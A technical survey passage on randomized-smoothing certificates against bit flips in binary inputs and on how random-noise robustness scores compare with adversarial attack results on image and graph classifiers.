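vote share > 1 − ½(p/(1 − p))ʳ, provided that (1 − p)ʳ ≥ ½.

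The formula also holds for more than two classes, because no other answer can win while the original has more than half the votes. It has no term for the number of bits or the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise treats the certificate as a function of the vote share alone.

No better guarantee is possible from the vote share alone. At p = 0.2, the formula requires a share above 87.5% to guarantee that no single flip can change the result. Suppose a classifier errs on 62.5% of the copies in which one pixel differs from the original input, and on no others. It errs on 0.2 × 62.5% = 12.5% of all copies, so its vote share is exactly 87.5%. If an attacker flips that pixel before the copies are made, the classifier errs on 0.8 × 62.5% = 50% of them, and the vote is tied.

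### 157 random flips against three chosen ones

At p = 0.2, about 157 of 784 pixels flip in each copy. A classifier that gives the same answer on 99.25% of such copies is very resistant to random flips, but that vote share only guarantees that the majority answer will survive up to three chosen flips.

| Chosen flips ruled out (p = 0.2) | Vote share must exceed | Smallest flip count of an equal vote with this share |
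|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 21 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 35 |
| 3 | 99.22% | 45 |
| 4 | 99.28% | 46 |
| 5 | 99.70% | 51 |

The short formula works only up to three flips, so the last two rows come from filling the groups one by one. With four flips, only 41% of copies (0.8⁴) match the altered input on all four bits, which is too few to swing the vote. The worst classifier must therefore also err on copies that match on only three, and those errors lose it more votes before the attack. As a result, four flips need hardly more agreement than three.

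The last column uses the formula for an equal vote over 784 pixels, where each pixel has little influence. The certificate must also hold for a classifier that depends only on the few pixels the attacker chose, so it greatly underestimates how many flips an equal vote can withstand. For example, on the image with a score of 22, about 74% of copies keep the original answer at p = 0.2. That share is too low to certify even one flip, although changing the answer takes 12 flips with or without smoothing.

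A tester who knows the type of classifier being smoothed can prove stronger guarantees. Lee and colleagues show this for decision trees that use each feature at most once, where a step-by-step calculation gives the exact worst case. They tested the method on molecules described by 1,024 bits, each marking whether a chemical substructure is present. A single flip could always reverse an ordinary tree's prediction, and smoothed trees were consistently more robust. The exact worst-case probability of the original answer exceeded the general certificate's lower bound by an average of 0.36 for one flip and 0.40 for two.

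### Choosing the flip probability

With more noise, the same vote share proves resistance to more chosen flips, because noisy copies of the altered input become harder to tell from noisy copies of the original.

| Flip probability p | Average flips per copy (784 bits) | Share needed for 1 flip | For 2 flips | For 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 99.5% | 99.995% | 99.99995% |
| 0.1 | 78 | 94.4% | 99.4% | 99.93% |
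| 0.2 | 157 | 87.5% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 235 | 78.6% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.4 | 314 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 74.7% |

But more noise also makes the copies harder to classify, so users of the method normally train the network on noisy inputs. At p = 0.5, every copy consists of random bits, whatever the input was. The vote is then the same for every image, so no attacker can change it, but it is useless for classification.

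Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet photographs. Their noise kept each colour value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaced it with another of the 256 levels, so the results count changed values rather than bit flips. When the noise kept half the values, the vote was right on 66.6% of photographs, but none were certified against three changes. When it kept a fifth, accuracy fell to 52.4%, but 17.6% of photographs had a correct answer certified against any seven changes. When it kept a tenth, accuracy fell to 35.0% and the certified share to 10.0%.

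### How many copies does a certificate take?

The exact vote share is an average over all 2ⁿ possible copies, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence limit instead of the observed share. Suppose 88% of 1,000 copies agree at p = 0.2. The 99.9% lower confidence limit is about 85%, which is too low to prove resistance to even one chosen flip. If 88% of 100,000 copies agree, the limit is about 87.7%, which is just enough.

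The sample size also caps the number of flips that even a unanimous vote can certify:

| Copies, all with the same answer (p = 0.2) | Flips ruled out with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds only two or three flips to the certificate. There is also a small chance that a misleading sample makes the certificate wrong, a risk that doesn't arise with the exact solvers used on small binarized networks.

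According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quantum algorithm that needs quadratically fewer runs of the classifier for the same accuracy.

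With more than two classes, a tester can also estimate the runner-up's share of the votes and compare it with the winner's. This can certify an answer that wins with less than half the votes, which the two-class formula cannot do. In a test with Gaussian noise, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that this comparison raised the average certified ℓ2 distance from 0.50 to 0.61. Estimating the second share uses up some of the allowed sampling error, but how the tester divided that error between the two shares made no significant difference.

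### Certified flips on handwritten digits

Lee and colleagues certified a convolutional network on MNIST digits with every pixel converted to black or white. They used p = 0.2, 100,000 copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. For comparison, they smoothed a network with Gaussian noise, the standard choice for continuous inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly by the vote and certified against the stated number of flips.

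| Chosen flips | Certified accuracy, bit-flip noise | Certified accuracy, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 46.4% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 0% |
| 7 | 9.7% | 0% |

The average certified flip count was 3.5 with bit-flip noise and 2.4 with Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy barely falls between three and four flips because certifying four requires almost the same vote share as certifying three.

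The worst classifier for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a flat boundary, so the earlier formula for such boundaries gives the certified ℓ2 distance, σΦ⁻¹(vote share). Squaring this distance and rounding down gives the number of certified flips. The σ that matches p = 0.2 is about 0.59, and at that level even 100,000 unanimous copies certify only five flips, which explains the zeros in the table.

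Adding Gaussian noise to a binary input and rounding each value to 0 or 1 is the same as flipping bits at random. Lee and colleagues prove that the bit-flip certificate is then at least as good as the Gaussian one, because the Gaussian one must also hold for classifiers that use the unrounded values. On the votes of their bit-flip network, the Gaussian certificate covered an average of 1.8 flips, compared with 3.5 for the bit-flip certificate.

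Testing every possible change of one or two pixels showed how much the bit-flip certificate underestimates robustness. The vote stayed correct on 95.4% of images under any single flip, close to the certified 92.1%, and on 92.6% under any two flips, well above the certified 77.4%. The extra robustness comes from how this particular network behaves, which can't be determined from the vote share.

### Separate noise for zeros and ones

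A single flip probability works badly on inputs with few 1s, such as malware features. Bojchevski and colleagues studied this problem in graphs, which are networks of items joined by links. In Cora-ML, a graph of 2,810 research papers, each possible citation between two papers is a bit. Flipping those bits with probability 0.01 would add about 28 links per paper, whereas the average paper has only six.

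They therefore use one probability, p₊, for turning a 0 into a 1 and another, p₋, for turning a 1 into a 0. They also certify additions and deletions separately. By the same argument as before, the vote withstands any r deletions if

vote share > 1 − ½(p₋/(1 − p₊))ʳ, provided that (1 − p₊)ʳ ≥ ½.

Each Cora-ML paper also has 2,879 bits that record which words appear in its abstract, about 51 of which are 1s. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, an average copy of a paper loses about 30 words and gains about 28, so it has roughly as many words as the original. Proving resistance to ten deletions requires a vote share of about 99.7%, while proving resistance to four additions requires 99.95%. The noise deletes most words anyway, but it rarely adds any particular word, so an attacker's additions change the copies more than deletions do.

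Bojchevski and colleagues tested this noise on a graph neural network that classifies each paper in a graph using its own words and those of linked papers. They used a million noisy copies and a 99% confidence level, and allowed the attacker to change words anywhere in the graph.

| Noise applied to the words | Average certified deletions | Average certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ = p₋ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
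| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Each count assumes that the attacker either only deletes words or only adds them. Noise that never adds words gives the best protection against deletions, but it can't certify more than three additions, even if the vote is unanimous. After four additions, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the altered input's copies have lost all the added words. The other 59% could not have come from the original input, so the vote on the original input gives no evidence about how the classifier treats them.

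Robustness was harder to certify against changes to links than to words, and hardest against added links. Most papers have so few links that a handful of new ones to papers on another subject can easily mislead the network. On black-and-white MNIST digits, setting p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.2 certified many more images against deletions than setting both to 0.2, and about as many against additions.

The grouping also saves computation. Lee and colleagues sort copies by their total number of changes, which took four days for ImageNet for each combination of noise level and number of certified changes. Bojchevski and colleagues compute the same certificates in 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to collect the votes.

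*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adapts smoothing to the discrete features of Windows programs by grouping them, hiding some and adding noise to others.

### Recent certificates compared with attacks

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies flips of up to 36 binary concepts that control an image generator. Flipping a concept changes the picture the classifier receives. On RIVAL-10, a ten-class image collection, the average certified count was 1.0 at p = 0.05, about 1.8 at p = 0.1 and up to 3.1 at p = 0.2. With 1,000 copies per image, the highest counts that could be certified were one, two and four flips respectively. The averages are close to these limits, so a larger sample might have certified more. On a collection of 200 bird species, the average was below 0.01. This reflects real fragility, because flipping a single concept there changed an unsmoothed network's answer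 about 43% of the time.

Some current certificates for binary features don't cover even one flip. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to network traffic records, which include yes-or-no flags. The certified ℓ2 distances are at most 0.15, but flipping one flag changes the record by a distance of 1.

On black-and-white digits, the certified flip counts are not far below the counts at which attacks succeed. Lee and colleagues certified just over half of their test images against four flips, while Balkanski and colleagues' greedy search fooled an ordinary network on 80% of images with at most seven. These results come from different classifiers, so the difference doesn't measure how much the certificate underestimates robustness. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) presents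 Box-NN, a classifier built for certification that does better, certifying at least half of MNIST test images against any 13 changed pixels.

Graph classifiers are easier to attack. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for harmful link changes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best sets of changes found so far. On Cora-ML, adding or removing at most ten links was enough to change the classification of all but two of the targeted papers. An earlier gradient-based attack had failed on 16. In a separate test on the same graph, *EvA* used a certificate that covered three deleted links and no added ones.

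In that test, the attack aimed to reduce the number of certified papers instead of changing their labels. Changing 5% of the links pushed certified accuracy below the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The vote's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so someone who checked only that would not have noticed the attack.

The attack doesn't make any certificate false. A certificate applies to the input the tester has, even if someone has already altered it. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that if the unaltered graph is within the certified number of flips of the altered one, the vote gives the same answer on both.

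## Can a classifier pass random-noise tests and still fail against every attack?

Smoothing protects a vote over noisy copies of an input, but most users run the classifier only once per input. Run that way, it can do extremely well on a noise test even when an attacker can fool it on every image.

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that an answer stays correct under a stated distribution of random changes. Adversarial robustness requires the answer to stay correct under every change within a budget. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 229 networks trained on seven image datasets. Its random changes are continuous noise rather than bit flips. Noise of size 0.03 changes each pixel value by at most that amount, which is close to the standard budget of 8/255 and far too little to turn a black pixel white.

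### Two scores that count different images

These are the results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Correct answers kept, noise of 0.03 | Correct answers kept, noise of 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
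| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Light noise barely lowers the ordinary network's accuracy, but AutoAttack finds an error for every test image. Training on noise improves accuracy under noise, but accuracy under AutoAttack remains zero.

The noise scores cover only images that the network classified correctly at first. The attack score covers all test images and counts any that the network already gets wrong as failures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise. That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that adversarially trained networks misclassify from the start.

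Multiplying each noise score by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the approximate share of all images that the network classifies correctly under noise. At 0.03, this share is 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. The noise-trained network also leads at 0.08, 86% to 82%, but trails at 0.12, 66% to 80%. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier worse for someone who expects only light noise and no attacker.

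### How a network can withstand noise but not attacks

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain how a classifier can be highly accurate and stable under heavy noise but still vulnerable to small attacks. In their simplest model, the inputs of each class are spread through a ball of radius 1. The balls' two centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface midway between them.

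With ε = 0.1 in three dimensions, the balls overlap so much that the classifier is wrong about 43% of uniformly distributed points. In 3,072 dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies very close to any flat surface through its centre. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.1 away from it, which has three consequences:

- The classifier is wrong about fewer than one point in ten million.
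- An attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but about one point in ten million.
- A random change of length 1, ten times the usual distance to the boundary, alters the answer only about once in 20,000 tries.

The gradient gives the direction of the attack, and the same change fools the classifier on almost every other point in the class. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for boundaries that aren't flat.

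Random-noise tests miss the weakness because there is a gap between the typical points and the boundary. In a second model, the classes fill the two halves of a single ball, with no gap between them. Typical points then lie so close to the boundary that random changes of a fixed length still change some answers, however many dimensions there are.

The same contrast appears in a majority vote over binary pixels. On uniformly random inputs, most votes are close to a tie, and noise that flips each pixel with probability 0.2 changes about 30% of answers at any large input size. If 55% of the pixels agree with the answer, the same noise changes it less than 2% of the time with 784 pixels and less than once in ten billion times with 7,840. At either size, an attacker needs to flip only about 5% of the pixels, a quarter as many as the noise flips.

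Sutton and colleagues then tested trained networks. They attacked each image along the gradient, noted the length of the smallest successful change, and tried 2,000 random changes at several multiples of that length. The last three columns show the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes succeeded.

| Test images | Open to the attack | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
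|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pairs of classes | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

An image counted if at least one of its 2,000 random changes fooled the classifier, so the chance that a single random change would fool it was much lower than these percentages. When the random changes were ten times the length of the attack's change, 83 of the 2,000 fooled the classifier on one picture of a cat, and four did on one picture of an aeroplane.

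Even so, noise succeeded far more often than the flat-boundary model predicts. If a flat boundary lies at distance d, a random change of length L crosses it with a probability of at most

½(1 − d²/L²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and L = 10d, that is about one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should almost never succeed. The most likely explanation is that the distance to the boundary was shorter than the length the attack found. That length is only an upper limit on the distance, because the attack searched in just one direction. If the true distance were 60% of that length, about one random change in 2,000 would succeed. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

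Training on noise didn't remove the weakness here either. For a classifier that told ships from trucks, adding noise of up to 0.5 per pixel value during training reduced test accuracy from 95.8% to 85.4% and raised the attack's success rate on correctly classified test images from 78.0% to 83.5%. Ford and colleagues found that noise training gave some resistance to attacks, but a network's errors can move farther from an image and still lie within a fixed attack budget.

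### The case for a bounded failure rate

Many systems face dust, interference and worn sensors rather than attackers. Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for such systems. Safety requires the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level, which needn't be zero.

Safety standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, set acceptable levels of risk according to how critical a system is. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, the relevant figure is the probability that it fails when needed. A worst-case test can show that a harmful input exists, but it can't measure that probability.

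Verification researchers make the same case. Zhang et al. (2022), in *PRoA*, say worst-case verification may be "unduly pessimistic" for realistic applications. *PROVEN* (2018) shows that when the noise distribution is known, a guarantee that holds with 99.99% probability covers significantly larger changes than a worst-case guarantee does.

Plain sampling needs many samples to show that a failure rate is very low. Some estimators that Zhao reviews use multi-level splitting instead. They keep the noisy copies that come closest to an error, generate new copies near them, and repeat. The probability of an error is then the product of several much larger probabilities, each of which takes few samples to estimate.

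*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite sample can verify that the share of harmful changes is below a given limit. That is true if verification means certainty, but for other components engineers accept limits with a stated level of confidence.

The more serious objection is that an attacker who finds a rare harmful change once can use it every time, instead of sampling changes at random. Zhao largely accepts this, linking adversarial robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. The remaining disagreement is about whether a particular system has attackers.

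### Tolerating 1% of changes

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues propose a criterion between the average and the worst case. The tester chooses a tolerance ρ, and an image passes if the share of random changes around it that cause an error is at most ρ. Robey and colleagues train for this by sampling changes and reducing the average loss over the worst of them. They argue that adversarial training gives up accuracy to guard against a small set of rare changes.

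In a linear model with two classes, the loss in accuracy provably shrinks as 1/√d in d dimensions for any tolerance ρ above zero, but it doesn't vanish at ρ = 0. Even a small tolerance makes the loss small because it excludes the rare random changes that move the input far towards the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of random changes of length ε move the input less than 0.042ε towards the boundary, while an attacker can move it by the full ε.

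| Training (CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Images that pass at ρ = 1% | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| With a tolerance (Robey and colleagues) | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method scores best on its own criterion but gives almost no protection against an attacker. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Its accuracy under attack was 94.5%, compared with 26.0% for the new method. The argument that adversarial training loses too much ordinary accuracy is therefore much weaker for simple digits than for photographs.

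Zhang and colleagues object that this scoring includes images the network misclassified before any change, and they argue that staying wrong under noise isn't robustness. But the published formula compares each answer with the true label, so an image that stays wrong counts as a failure and lowers the score. When Zhang and colleagues counted only images that were classified correctly before any change, adversarial training passed 98.0% of them and their version of the tolerance method passed 92.6%. As shares of all images, those figures become about 82% and 83%.

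With a 1% tolerance and five flips, a 784-pixel image can pass even if 24 billion different sets of pixels cause an error. The single-pixel rule passes on every image it classifies correctly, because five random flips hit its one pixel only 0.6% of the time. With zero tolerance (ρ = 0), the criterion becomes the ordinary worst-case test if every set of up to five flips is possible.

### When the tester assumes the wrong noise

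A failure rate applies only to the noise used to measure it. In the *PRBench* tests, the network trained on uniform noise kept 70.5% of its correct answers under uniform noise of size 0.12, but only 49.3% under Gaussian noise of the same nominal size. The adversarially trained network's figure fell much less, from 94.9% to 91.5%.

The direction of the flips can matter more than their number. Suppose that in the vote over 784 pixels with a score of 22, the black pixels are the 403 that agree with the answer. Noise that flips every pixel with probability 0.05 makes about 39 flips and changes the answer about 4% of the time. A fading printer that turns black pixels white with the same probability makes only about 20 flips. All of them lower the score, so the answer changes about 98% of the time.

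*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the most harmful noise distribution in a permitted set. The search adjusts a mixture of normal distributions, draws noise from it at low resolution, and enlarges the noise to the image's size. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 kept 97.2% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 76.3% under the learned noise and none under AutoAttack.

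The score under the most harmful permitted noise distribution provably lies between the worst-case score and the score under any one permitted distribution. If every distribution within the budget is permitted, the score under the most harmful one equals the worst-case score, because a distribution can put all its probability on one harmful change. A tester therefore has to decide which kinds of noise are plausible.

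The search also doesn't always find the most harmful noise. In one comparison at 16/255, the network kept 84.2% of its correct answers under noise that adapted to each image, but only 73.3% under noise that ignored the image. The adaptive noise should have done at least as much damage, because the search was free to ignore the image too. The measured scores are therefore upper limits on the conservative score, and a better search could lower them.

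### Recent tests on binary data

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent comparison for binary inputs. It tests both random noise and attacks on WiSARD, a classifier that splits a binary input into small groups of bits and looks up each group in a table of patterns from training. WiSARD then picks the class whose training patterns match the most groups.

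Noise and attacks alter the numeric inputs, which the system then converts to bits by comparing each number with several thresholds. A bit flips only if its number crosses a threshold. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a value of 0.34 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.07, only the threshold at 0.4 is within reach, so at most one bit can flip. If the bits that can flip appear in q groups, and the winning class leads by more than 2q groups, no noise or attack within the budget can change the answer.

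Coutinho and colleagues use random noise to test sensitivity and don't count it as an attack. In their MNIST experiments, using more thresholds per pixel could make attacks much more successful while hardly changing ordinary accuracy. The perturbation budgets apply before the inputs are converted to bits, so the results don't give a random-flip count or a smallest flip count.

*ACTS* (2026) tests classifiers that identify which cipher encrypted a file. Flipping ten random bytes changed 8.6% of a random forest's answers and none of the answers from two linear classifiers. Adding 16 zero bytes to the start of the file changed 76.1% of the forest's answers and nearly half of the linear classifiers'. This change required no search. Its Hamming distance is large because it shifts every later byte, but a test that only flips bytes in place would never produce it.

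### Transmission errors, scanners and forgers

Random tests are best suited to transmission errors, because engineers can measure how often a channel flips bits. If the flips are rare and independent, testing every possible single flip is better still. At a flip probability of one in a million, only about one 784-bit image in 1,300 arrives with any error, and nearly all of those have a single flip. If none of the 784 single flips changes the classifier's answer for an image, the error rate for that image is at most about three in ten million, which is the chance of two or more flips. Channels that produce errors in bursts need a test that includes bursts.

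Scanner noise is harder to describe than independent flips because dirt and misalignment affect neighbouring pixels together, and faded ink flips pixels mostly in one direction. Repeated scans of the same pages are therefore better evidence of how a classifier handles scanner noise than tests with independent flips. A search over plausible noise distributions can show how much the result depends on the scanner's condition.

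Testing a classifier against a forger requires a search for harmful flips, or a certificate that rules them out. The search should allow only changes the forger can make. For example, someone with a pen can turn white pixels black but can't easily do the reverse. Even a forger who alters documents at random can benefit from unlimited attempts. If each altered copy has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling the classifier, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.
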